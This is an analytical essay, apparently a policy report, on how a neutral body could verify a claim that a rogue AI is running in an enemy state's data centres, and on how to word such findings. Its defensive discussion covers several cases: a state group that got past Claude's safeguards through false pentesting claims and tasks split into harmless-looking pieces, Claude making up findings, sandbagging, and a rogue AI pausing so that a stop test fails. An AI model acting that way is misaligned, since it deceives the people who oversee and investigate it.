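The IAEA tested the Niger documents by comparing their form, format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were "not authentic", as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* records. Outside experts agreed. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that month that one letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had been out of office since 1989.

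ElBaradei called only these specific allegations unfounded, and said the agency would look into any further evidence that Iraq had tried to import nuclear material. Likewise, if the neutral body catches A in one forgery, the rogue AI might still exist, because a government that is sure of its case may forge evidence to speed things up. But from then on, the body should not rely on anything that only A can vouch for.

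In the case of Iran, the agency had additional information from more than ten states, including financial and travel records. Intelligence services trade reports, so these states may all have been repeating one source. Its check on a foreign weapons expert is more convincing, because the agency verified through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002.

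#### The germ warfare commission of 1952

In 1952, during the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading plague, cholera and other diseases with infected insects and objects. They rejected an American proposal that the ICRC investigate. Instead, the World Peace Council, which was aligned with the Soviet Union, assembled the International Scientific Commission. Its members came from Britain, Sweden, France, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union, and the best known was the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham. The scientists spent the summer in China and North Korea and concluded that the United States had used germ weapons. They relied mainly on specimens, laboratory results and witnesses that their hosts presented.

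In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published extracts from twelve Soviet documents, and the historians Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published English translations the same year. According to testimony in the documents, people on the North Korean side prepared two false areas of infection for the scientists' visit, and Soviet advisers set off explosions near the scientists' lodgings to frighten them into leaving. In a May 1953 message, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that it had been misled and that the accusations were fictitious.

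Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, historians at York University in Toronto who argue that the United States probably did use germ weapons, dispute these documents because of doubts about their origin and custody. The Japanese journalist had only handwritten copies, and outside researchers have not been able to examine the originals. Most of the documents date from the spring of 1953, shortly after Stalin's death, when his successors were using the affair against each other.

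Those doubts are reasonable, but there is also evidence from outside the Soviet archives. Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, called the affair a false alarm in a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013. His account and the Soviet documents differ on how far the deception was planned, but both contradict the charges, which makes the commission's conclusion very hard to defend.

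Needham and his colleagues were competent scientists who could judge whether an insect carried plague, but they could not tell who had put it in the field. A neutral body could likewise confirm that a real AI agent was running on a server in A without being able to tell that A's own engineers had started it that morning.

### What a forger would have had to know

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program shut down many of the organisers' computers. Security companies named it Olympic Destroyer and tried to work out who wrote it. One clue, the program's Rich header, pointed strongly to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea. The Rich header is a hidden block of data that Microsoft's tools leave in the programs they build, recording which tools were used. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to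 the one in an earlier Lazarus program.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header described a compiler (a tool that turns source code into a program) from the 1990s, but a much newer compiler had built the code. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others.

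The forger needed only a sample of an old Lazarus program, which many researchers had. The false clue worked at first because it was obscure, but the forger had overlooked a second detail that exposed it. A more careful forger would have avoided this mistake by using the old compiler. The neutral body should therefore ask who knew enough to plant each clue.

Evidence is harder to fake when it must match unpublished records. Suppose a cloud company in a neutral country has records of 20 transfers from a rented server to a machine in A. Before telling A what the records show, the neutral body can ask A for the time and size of each transfer. If all 20 sizes match to the byte, A almost certainly did not make them up, unless it has broken into the cloud company.

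But A would also know the sizes if it had rented the server and carried out the attack itself. Although the test is good at distinguishing real activity from invented activity, it can't show whether A was the victim or the attacker.

### Tools that prove one thing and hide the rest

B might be willing to show that a log contains no traffic to the addresses A has listed, but not if the log also reveals when the army's trains run. Five techniques can help with this problem. They can show that a record is unaltered or that it has a certain property, but none of them can detect whether an accurately recorded event was staged.

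#### A dated fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If anyone changes a single letter in the file, the string changes completely, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. To commit itself to a file m without showing it, A picks a long random number r and publishes the hash of both:

h = H(r, m)

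Later A reveals r and m, and anyone can check that they produce h. The random number r prevents B from guessing m. Without it, if A committed to the name of one data centre, B could hash the names of all its data centres and see which one matched.

For example, A gives the neutral body a hash on 3 June and the log itself on 20 June. If the hash matches the log, A had this log by 3 June and has not changed it since. A could still have forged it on 2 June. A could also have submitted hashes of ten different versions and revealed only the most convenient one, so the body should record every hash A submits and insist on seeing the version behind each one.

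A can also prove that one entry was in a long log while keeping the other entries secret. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, which it publishes. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove later that an entry was in the log, A shows that entry and 20 of the intermediate hashes.

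None of this has to be installed before the war, but a hash made in June cannot show that a log existed in March.

#### A witnessed web session

When a browser opens a secure web page, the site proves its identity, and then the browser and the site use the same secret keys. A user who saves the page can therefore alter it, and the encryption will not expose the change. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, adds a witness to the connection. The user and the witness each hold part of the keys, so the user cannot fake the site's reply alone and the witness cannot read it. The witness signs a commitment to the reply, and the user decides which lines to reveal.

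Suppose a hospital in A believes the AI has stolen its access key for an inference provider. The hospital opens its billing page with the neutral body as witness and reveals one line, a charge for 40 million tokens on 3 June. This proves that the provider's site displayed that charge, but the hospital's own staff could have run up the bill. The proof also fails if the neutral body colludes with the hospital.

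The body could use this check on the first day, because the provider doesn't have to install anything or even know about it. But it only works for pages that are still online, so it can't authenticate a page that somebody saved last month. Email is sometimes easier to authenticate, because many email companies already sign outgoing messages.

#### A proof about a log

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, the checker sets a series of random challenges. A lying prover has a one in two chance of passing each challenge, so the chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million. Newer versions need no back and forth and put the whole proof in one file.

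B could commit to a month of connection logs from one data centre and then prove, without showing the logs to the neutral body, that none of the 40 addresses on A's list appears in them. Such a proof could be very valuable to B, which otherwise has no good way to show that something is absent.

However, the proof covers only the log that B committed to. If B deleted some lines first, the proof would still be valid. It also wouldn't cover a connection that bypassed the logging machine or used a forty-first address. To guard against deletions, a device on the data centre's links would have to publish a hash of the log every hour, starting before the dispute. The proof can come later, but experts need time to write and check a program for each type of log, so B probably couldn't produce a proof within 24 hours unless it had prepared.

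#### A chip's signature

Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. With hardware attestation, the processor uses this key to sign a statement about which software it has started. For example, one of B's servers could sign a statement that it has started only the railway timetable program, whose hash B registered in March. The neutral body could check the signature from abroad.

A valid signature proves that something with a genuine key signed the statement. It gives the body no information about the server in the next rack, and it may not reveal an attacker who exploits a flaw in the timetable program after the program has started. The belligerents also have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is American and one of the belligerents is China.

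B's engineers could also forge statements of this kind, because they have physical access to the server in their own data centre. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars, they observed the memory traffic of current servers, extracted signing keys and forged such statements. This technique depends on preparation more than the other four do, because the chips, an inventory of them and some protection against tampering must all be in place before the war.

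#### Questions to a model

An operator can let the neutral body query a model without handing over its weights. The body might take 50 notes that the agent left on victims' servers, have the operator's model write notes for the same situations, and compare the style. A close match would support the claim that an AI carried out the activity, and would point to a particular model.

The neutral body can't be sure which model is answering. The operator could connect an older one, or train the model to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can also differ from their labels even when nobody has a motive to deceive. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. The answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's own version. The researchers could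 tell because they could compare the services with the published weights, but the neutral body would not have the operator's weights.

In principle, the operator could make a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that it came from those weights. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. The most advanced models are much larger, and the proof would still not show that the committed weights are the ones that escaped. The model's answers are also not evidence that the operator can stop copies elsewhere, because the model has no information about that.

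Even query-only access reveals what the model can do, and a rival with enough of its answers could train an imitation. The operator can also learn from the questions what evidence the body has. Capping the number of questions would limit both problems, as would mixing the important ones with many others. Query-only access doesn't require anything to be installed in advance, but the body would have a much better chance of noticing a substitute model if a neutral party had stored a thousand of the original model's answers in peacetime.

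### How much could be ready in time

The most thorough assessment of readiness is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford University. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider whether states could check each other's compliance with various AI agreements. They judge that states could not verify an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies, the category closest to A's claim, if they implemented it today. After five years of serious effort, the answer becomes "maybe". For rules about what data centres compute, it changes from no to yes over the same period.

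Under one possible scheme, data centres would install simple devices made only for verification, and the states would jointly build and inspect a separate data centre that can analyse secret data without revealing it. The neutral body could test B's logs there, or even a model, without removing anything.

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. But their scheme needs the active participation of the state under examination. They think observation from outside, such as satellite images, can show roughly what a state has built but not what its computers are doing. In a war, B could unplug the devices. The neutral body would know that B had unplugged them, which might be suspicious or might mean only that B feared espionage.

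TEE.fail, published three months after the Oxford report, makes schemes that rely on the chips' own keys look less secure wherever a hostile owner controls the building. Verification devices would need sealed enclosures and regular inspections, and states would have to agree on both in peacetime.

Nightly hashing is far simpler. Starting tomorrow, any state could hash its data centres' connection logs every night and deposit the hashes in a neutral country, without an agreement and without revealing the logs. B could then at least prove that it had not rewritten its older logs after A's message arrived.

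## Weighing the rival explanations and wording the finding

Even a genuine log can be consistent with several of the five explanations. The neutral body therefore needs a method for weighing them, and must then word its finding so that neither A nor B can exaggerate it.

### Bayes' rule and the five explanations

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H once a piece of evidence E has come in:

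P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the explanation before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the explanations. To compare two explanations, the body doesn't need P(E). It can multiply the earlier odds of the first against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. The result is the new odds.

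To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before looking at the evidence, the neutral body gives a rogue AI a probability of 5 per cent, because such cases have almost no precedent, and people with AI tools 40 per cent, because they are common. The body then finds agent-like activity in the logs, with thousands of quick and varied actions against many targets. Later, the company that supposedly operates the AI announces that it has stopped its system, but the activity continues.

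| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of agent-like activity | Probability after that evidence | Chance of activity continuing after the stop | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI | 5% | 0.9 | 8% | 0.7 | 23% |
| An AI directed by a state | 25% | 0.9 | 42% | 0.2 | 33% |
| People using AI tools | 40% | 0.3 | 22% | 0.3 | 27% |
| An authorised system beyond its scope | 10% | 0.5 | 9% | 0.05 | 2% |
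| Fabricated evidence | 20% | 0.5 | 19% | 0.2 | 15% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of agent-like activity gives 4.5, 22.5, 12, 5 and 10, which add up to 54. The rogue AI's share is 4.5 ÷ 54, or about 8 per cent. Repeating the calculation for the continued activity raises that share to about 23 per cent.

The state's AI is still ahead, at 33 per cent. Agent-like activity is equally probable whether the AI is rogue or a state directs it, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, and more logs of the same kind would not help separate them. The continued activity does help, because its ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, which raises the odds of a rogue AI against a state's AI from 0.2 to 0.7.

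The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The combined evidence multiplies the odds of a rogue AI against everything else by about 5.8. If B's generals start at 1 per cent, they end at between 5 and 6 per cent, while A's generals might start at 20 per cent and end at 59. Both sides can handle the evidence correctly and still disagree, so the neutral body should publish the chances it used to weigh the evidence and let each side put in its own starting figure. Many European forensic laboratories do something similar when they give a court a likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the judge.

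### When two pieces of evidence are really one

The calculation treated the agent-like activity and the continued activity as independent under each explanation, but they may not be. If A invented the logs, it probably also extended them past the announced stop, because a forger who has written thousands of entries can easily add a few hundred more. The chance of apparent continued activity under fabrication would then be perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.2. A state that wants its own AI to look like a runaway would also arrange both, so the chance under that explanation might rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

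With those two changes, the probability of a rogue AI after both pieces of evidence falls from 23 to 12 per cent. The probability that it was the state's AI rises to 43 per cent, and the probability of fabrication rises to 30. In the extreme case, where the later records only repeat what the earlier ones implied, the probability of a rogue AI stays at 8 per cent.

For each pair of records, the neutral body should ask whether one person could have produced both. A log from A's army may count as one piece of evidence when paired with a log from a hospital in A, but much closer to two when paired with records from an inference provider in a country outside the war.

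### Errors from AI-assisted analysis

The neutral body's own analysis can also create false agreement. For example, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship nearly led to a clash in the spring of 2026. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East, and the American military made plans to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

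According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at the US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which made the mistake look like finished work but did not check it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the error.

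CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not comment. Many news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so they count as one source. They also disagree about who said what. The Indian Express attributes the descriptions "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two people, while The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* attributes both to one.

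Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued in Global Times that analysts should keep checking information against several sources. This is harder if the sources use the same AI. An opinion article summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns of "synthetic consensus", in which government agencies appear to agree independently but have all relied on the same models and overlapping data. If the neutral body's two teams both ask the same model whether a log looks like an AI's work, the second answer adds almost no evidence.

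People checking the log entries behind a finding should write down what the entries show before they see the AI's conclusion. An analyst who had read the ship's manifest this way might have caught the error before any aircraft took off.

### What the provider saw in the GTG-1002 campaign

The leading explanation in the invented example is that the AI belongs to the state, and a real campaign shows how much a state's AI can resemble a rogue one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which makes the Claude AI models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

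The group told Claude that its members worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their defences. It also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. AI News reports four to six of these decisions per campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

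A victim's logs might show the hours Claude spent working, but they would not show the minutes GTG-1002's operators spent approving its steps. Anthropic could see both because the group used its service. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the victims could easily have concluded that nobody was in charge. In the actual operation, if everyone in the group had stopped typing, Claude would presumably have reached the next approval point within hours and waited.

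Outsiders could check very little of this. The report names no victims and gives no internet addresses or file fingerprints for other security teams to look for in their own logs. It also does not explain how the company linked the group to China. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

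PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the claim regarding Claude's share of the work. It cites Dan Tentler, a security expert who told the technology site Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Other critics complained about the missing technical details.

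The critics are right to question the figure, because Anthropic says it derived it from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. An AI can therefore do 90 per cent of the work and achieve much less than 90 per cent of the results. But the critics' doubts do not show that the figure is wrong, since Anthropic could see the requests and they could not. A neutral body could have settled much of the argument by examining a sample of the requests under a confidentiality agreement.

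Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. This cut off the group's access to Claude, but Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the group switched to another model. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to the victims' networks on to other teams, which might have continued the intrusions by hand after the last ban. An observer who saw the intrusions continue could have mistaken them for the work of an AI that had survived its shutdown.

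### Why loss of control is the hardest to prove

Outside traces record what a system did, but they can't show whether its operator could have stopped it, because an unused off switch leaves no trace. Hugging Face's logs therefore could not show whether OpenAI was able to stop its agents.

A failed shutdown is weak evidence that nobody can stop the AI. The operator may have faked the attempt, cancelled the wrong key or overlooked a copy, or someone else may hold a working key. For example, A's engineers could make an honest and complete effort and still fail because a thief in a third country controls the AI.

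In the invented example, the odds of a rogue AI against a state's AI start at 1 to 5. To reach 9 to 1, the neutral body would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 45. Even if a rogue AI were certain to produce that evidence, the chance of a state producing it by directing its own AI would have to be about 2 per cent or less. A failed shutdown is much weaker evidence, because a state that wants its AI to look unstoppable can leave it running.

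Repeating the shutdown may add little evidence, because a state that fakes one failure will probably fake them all. Three failures, each with a ratio of 3.5, would give a combined ratio of about 43 if they were independent, but if the state would fake all three, the combined ratio may be hardly higher than 3.5. The body would learn more from evidence that a state could fake only by harming itself, such as serious damage by the AI to the state that supposedly directs it.

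### A timed stop test

If the suspected operator cooperates, the neutral body can directly test whether the operator controls the AI. The design below is a proposal based on the reasoning above, not an established procedure.

1. The operator lists every account, key and service that its AI uses. The body asks inference providers and cloud companies outside the war for the same information, and compares the lists.
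2. Observers at several victims in neutral countries agree on what to count, such as the number of commands from the AI every ten minutes. They record this for at least a day before the test.
3. The body picks one key or service at random, and a random moment to cut it. It tells the operator only a few minutes in advance, and does not tell the observers or the other belligerent at all.
4. The operator makes the cut, and the company that provides the service confirms the exact time. If possible, that company makes the cut itself.
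5. The observers submit their counts before they learn when the cut took place.
6. The body restores the service if it is safe to do so, and repeats the test at another random moment. It also picks some moments at which nobody cuts anything, to see how often the activity stops by itself.

The random timing matters because activity can stop for unrelated reasons. If the activity was going to end that day anyway, and was equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it would end in the ten minutes after the cut is 1 in 144, because a day has 144 ten-minute periods. If it stops promptly, resumes when the service returns and stops again at the next cut, the operator can almost certainly stop at least that part of it.

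If the activity continues, the result is much harder to interpret, because the AI may be rogue or it may not have needed that key. A partial drop suggests that several copies are running and that the cut reached some of them. The observers should keep counting for at least two weeks after an apparent stop, because OpenAI took nine days in July to find and shut down the last version of its model.

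#### How a state could stage the result

If A secretly directs the AI, A can hand over a key that the AI no longer uses and keep the AI running with another. A can do this without warning, so the random timing gives no protection. The outside companies' lists help a little, because A cannot easily leave out an account that a provider has already reported. But the AI may be running on A's own computers, for which no outside company has records.

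An operator that has lost control of its AI could try to hide this by running a second, obedient AI that attacks the same victims in the same style, then switching that one off on cue. To guard against this, the observers should count only activity they can link to intrusions from before the parties agreed to the test, for example because it uses the same stolen passwords.

The AI could also spoil the test. The agents that Pasquini and colleagues lured into a decoy often recognised it as a trap. A rogue AI that recognised the stop test might pause its activity for a few hours, which would make the operator seem to be in control.

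The test must also not make an attack easier. If A knew when B was going to cut a service, it could time an attack for that moment. The body should therefore cut only the AI's accounts and keys, and leave B's ordinary equipment alone.

### Reporting when records are missing

The neutral body will often have to report before it has all the records, or without ever getting them. Investigators faced this problem after 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 and killed all 269 people on board. The passenger jet had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, and the Soviet Union claimed the jet had been spying.

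The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, investigated without the flight recorders. In December 1983 it reported no sign that the crew knew they were off course and offered two main explanations. The crew could have left the autopilot following a compass heading instead of the planned route, or someone could have entered a starting position that was off by ten degrees of longitude. ICAO tested both in simulations but presented them only as possibilities.

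Soviet divers had recovered the recorders in the autumn of 1983, but Moscow kept this secret until 1992. Russia gave the tapes to ICAO in January 1993. They showed that the aircraft had held a constant heading since shortly after take-off, which supported the autopilot explanation and ruled out the error in the starting position. ICAO still could not tell whether the crew had never switched to the navigation system or had switched when the aircraft was already too far from its route for the system to take over.

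The 1983 report holds up well because it did not claim to know which explanation was right. A neutral body that lacks an operator's shutdown records can similarly list the remaining explanations, the record that would decide between them and who probably has it. It should not treat a refusal to share records as an admission of guilt, because B, unlike the Soviet Union, may only be trying to keep its train schedule secret.

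A report can also answer one question firmly and leave another open. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia. At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team that collected its own samples and passed them to outside laboratories.

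The OPCW's public summary of 12 April 2018 confirmed that Britain had identified the substance correctly. The OPCW named the substance only in a confidential report to the treaty's member states, and did not say who was responsible. Britain made the case against Russia separately, using its own intelligence. The summary also noted that the poison was very pure, which many readers took as a sign that a state had made it. Readers can infer an accusation from technical details even when the text makes none, so the neutral body should explain what each detail implies and how strongly.

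Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that a substance used to make BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work. The control sample had nothing to do with Salisbury. A or B could exploit a leaked result from the neutral body in the same way, so the report should describe all such controls from the start.

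The controls are worth copying. Before its two teams examine the evidence, the body could mix in logs from a break-in by human hackers and from a test with a known AI agent, without telling the teams which logs came from where. If a team classifies the human break-in as an AI's work, the body learns about the error before it reports on A's claim.

### Words for the finding

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the warning, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Official scales that assign percentages to such phrases do not entirely solve the problem, because the scales differ. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent in American intelligence reports, but at least 66 per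 cent in UN climate panel reports.

The neutral body should define its terms before it sees the evidence and print the definitions in every report. It could use a scale with five grades.

| Word | Probability | What the report must add |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 95% or more | The independent records that support it |
| Probable | 70% to 95% | The most probable alternative |
| Undetermined | 30% to 70%, or too little evidence for an estimate | The missing record and who may hold it |
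| Improbable | 5% to 30% | Evidence that would change the finding |
| Refuted | Less than 5% | The independent records that rule it out |

The experts should write "consistent with a rogue AI" only in a sentence that also lists the other explanations that fit the evidence. Otherwise a newspaper in A would quote the phrase as if it were proof.

In the invented example, fabrication ends up with a probability of 15 per cent, so the activity has an 85 per cent chance of being real, which is "probable". The three explanations in which an AI carries out the activity add up to about 59 per cent, so that proposition is "undetermined". The proposition that nobody can stop the AI is true only if the AI is rogue, which has a probability of 23 per cent, so it is "improbable". Neither piece of evidence helps show which of the three data centres the AI is in, so the body would have to call its presence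 in each one "undetermined".

The word "improbable" could falsely reassure B, because the evidence has raised the probability of a rogue AI from 5 to 23 per cent. Whether that is enough for B to act depends on what B would lose in a shutdown. The report should print the starting and final figures next to "improbable".

A single figure can also hide disagreement among the experts. An article summarised by Head Topics gives the example of President Barack Obama's advisers, who looked at much the same intelligence in 2011 and differed on whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. In the article's hypothetical, an AI merges their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent, which would look precise but hide why they disagreed. If one member of the neutral body puts the probability of a rogue AI at 10 per cent and another at 40, the report should give both figures and name the evidence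 they disagree about.

A finding on control might then read:

> As of 18:00 on 4 June, we think it unlikely that nobody can stop this activity. We put the probability at 23 per cent, up from 5 per cent before we examined the evidence, and our members' estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent. It is more likely that a state is directing the AI. The operator's shutdown records could change this finding. We asked for them on 2 June and have not received them.

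## Whether an endorsement should persuade the enemy

The experts put the chance that nobody can stop the AI at 23 per cent, and A still wants three data centres offline. B's government has to decide how high that chance must be before a shutdown is worth the loss, and how far it can trust the experts.

### Why A's letter is cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the sender and matters only if it changes what the receiver does. A's letter is cheap talk, not a costly signal. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) gives a state mobilising its army in a crisis as an example of a costly signal. Mobilising raises the risk of war, so it suggests that the state is really prepared to fight.

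Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing, or when the sender has no stake, as when someone tells a stranger the time. It fails between complete enemies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme case, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and both sides end up no better or worse off than if the message had been noise. Kydd cites the political scientist James Fearon's similar point that a state in a crisis wants to look tough whether or not it is willing to fight, so its threats prove little. Likewise, A wants B's computers off whether or not there is a rogue AI in them, so B would expect the same letter in either case.

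The interests of A and B are not completely opposed, though, because a real rogue AI could harm them both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of partial conflict. A sender knows a number that a receiver wants to know, and the two disagree somewhat about what the receiver should do with it. The sender then reveals only the range in which the number falls.

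Suppose A knows how dangerous the AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and B would like to disconnect that share of its computers. A wants B to disconnect 10 percentage points more. If B believed A's exact figures, A would add 0.1 to each of them, and B would stop believing them. But A can honestly choose between two messages, "minor" for dangers below 0.3 and "serious" for the rest. B responds with the middle of each range, disconnecting 15 per cent of its computers after the first message and 65 per cent after the second. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A would like 40 per cent, which is equally far from both responses. A prefers the smaller response below 0.3 and the larger one above it, so it has no reason to lie. If A wanted an extra 25 percentage points or more, it would have reason to lie even with only two messages, and B would learn nothing from them.

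In a war, A probably wants far more than an extra 0.25. B therefore needs information from somebody else.

### The probability at which B should shut down

Let p be the probability that the claim about a particular data centre is true. C is what B loses if it shuts down on a false claim, and L is the loss it averts if it shuts down on a true one. A shutdown costs B (1 − p) × C on average, and staying online costs it p × L. B should shut down if

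p > C/(C + L)

If L is four times C, the threshold is 20 per cent. The chance that there is a rogue AI at all is 23 per cent, just above the threshold. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that any such AI is in the first data centre, p for that data centre is only about 18 per cent, and B should leave it on.

The threshold also differs between data centres. C is much larger for the data centre that schedules the army's trains, because A could attack while the trains stand still. If C equals L there, the threshold is 50 per cent. If another data centre holds only programs that carry out commands from a model elsewhere, shutting it down prevents little harm, so L is small and the threshold approaches 100 per cent. Anything that makes a false alarm less harmful, such as a request that B can carry out in stages, lowers the threshold.

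L is only the part of the possible catastrophe that this shutdown would prevent, which may be small if the AI has copies in ten other countries. Nobody has measured L for a rogue AI, so people will disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks the AI could destroy both countries, and mistakenly counts that whole loss, might set L at 999 times C, which puts the threshold at 0.1 per cent. B would then have to comply with almost any plausible letter from an enemy.

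### How often the neutral body can be wrong

Suppose the neutral body either endorses A's claim about a data centre or declines to. B initially thinks the claim has a 5 per cent probability of being true. The false endorsement rate is the chance that the body endorses a claim if it is untrue. The table applies Bayes' rule to invented rates.

| True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Probability after an endorsement | Above 20%? |
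|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 39% | Yes |
| 60% | 10% | 24% | Yes |
| 60% | 30% | 9.5% | No |
| 90% | 30% | 14% | No |

An endorsement is enough to justify a shutdown if the body's false endorsement rate is 10 per cent, but not if it is 30 per cent, even if the body recognises 90 per cent of true claims. A body that wants to influence B should therefore work harder at rejecting false claims than at catching every true one. If it endorses 60 per cent of true claims, its false endorsement rate must be below about 12.6 per cent for an endorsement to justify a shutdown.

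B will want proof that the neutral body rarely endorses false claims. The body could test itself on invented claims, just as it could test its two teams on known break-ins. It would have to reject 23 invented claims without a mistake before B could be 95 per cent confident that it endorses fewer than 12.6 per cent of false claims. That is feasible in peacetime but probably not after A's message has arrived. The test claims would also have to be as convincing as the forgeries a state could produce.

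### The forger's calculation

A forger can raise the false endorsement rate by spending more. Let f be that rate, G what A gains if B shuts down on a false alarm, and K what the ruse costs A, including the work of forging and the expected damage if somebody exposes it. If B obeys every endorsement, a ruse pays when

f × G > K

Suppose G is 100. A cheap forgery, made of invented logs, costs 5 and fools the body 10 per cent of the time. A good forgery, in which A runs a real agent on rented servers and has it break into hospital computers in neutral countries, costs 20 and fools the body 30 per cent of the time. A's profit depends on how often B obeys an endorsement.

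| B obeys an endorsement | Profit from a cheap forgery | Profit from a good forgery | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −1 | −8 | No forgery |
| 60% of the time | 1 | −2 | Cheap forgery |
| Always | 5 | 10 | Good forgery |

When B seldom listens to the body, nobody bothers to deceive it. If the body then becomes known for a false endorsement rate of 10 per cent and B decides always to obey it, A switches to the good forgery, which raises the rate to 30 per cent. An endorsement then raises p to only 9.5 per cent, which is too low to justify obeying. The body's record from years when governments ignored it is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once they rely on it.

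Ruses also become more common when they benefit the side that uses them, so B starts from a lower probability that a claim is true. Suppose B used to expect 5 true claims for every 95 false ones, and the false ones double to 190. With the good forgeries, the body endorses 3 of the 5 true claims and 57 of the 190 false ones, so an endorsed claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the same chance B gave any claim before it had experts.

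In principle, B could deter A from lying by acting on fewer than half of the endorsements, chosen at random. But B would then leave real rogue AIs running more than half the time, and any government would find it hard to explain to its public that it had decided at random whether to act against one.

Raising K is more practical. If A lost another 11 on average when exposed, it would gain from neither forgery, even if B always obeyed. In peacetime B could threaten sanctions, but in a war it is already doing all the damage it can, so the added penalty has to come from other countries. Neutral states could agree beforehand to cut trade with any government that forges a rogue AI claim. They would have reason to, because A's agent would have attacked hospitals on their territory. The neutral body can help by announcing at the start that it will publish any forgery it finds. Once exposed, A would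 also be unable to warn B about a real rogue AI later, though a government that expects to win the war next month may not care.

### When a neutral mediator is not believed

Kydd uses a model of mediation and the examples of two wars to challenge the idea that the experts should have no preference between A and B. That idea seems obvious because so much depends on trust.

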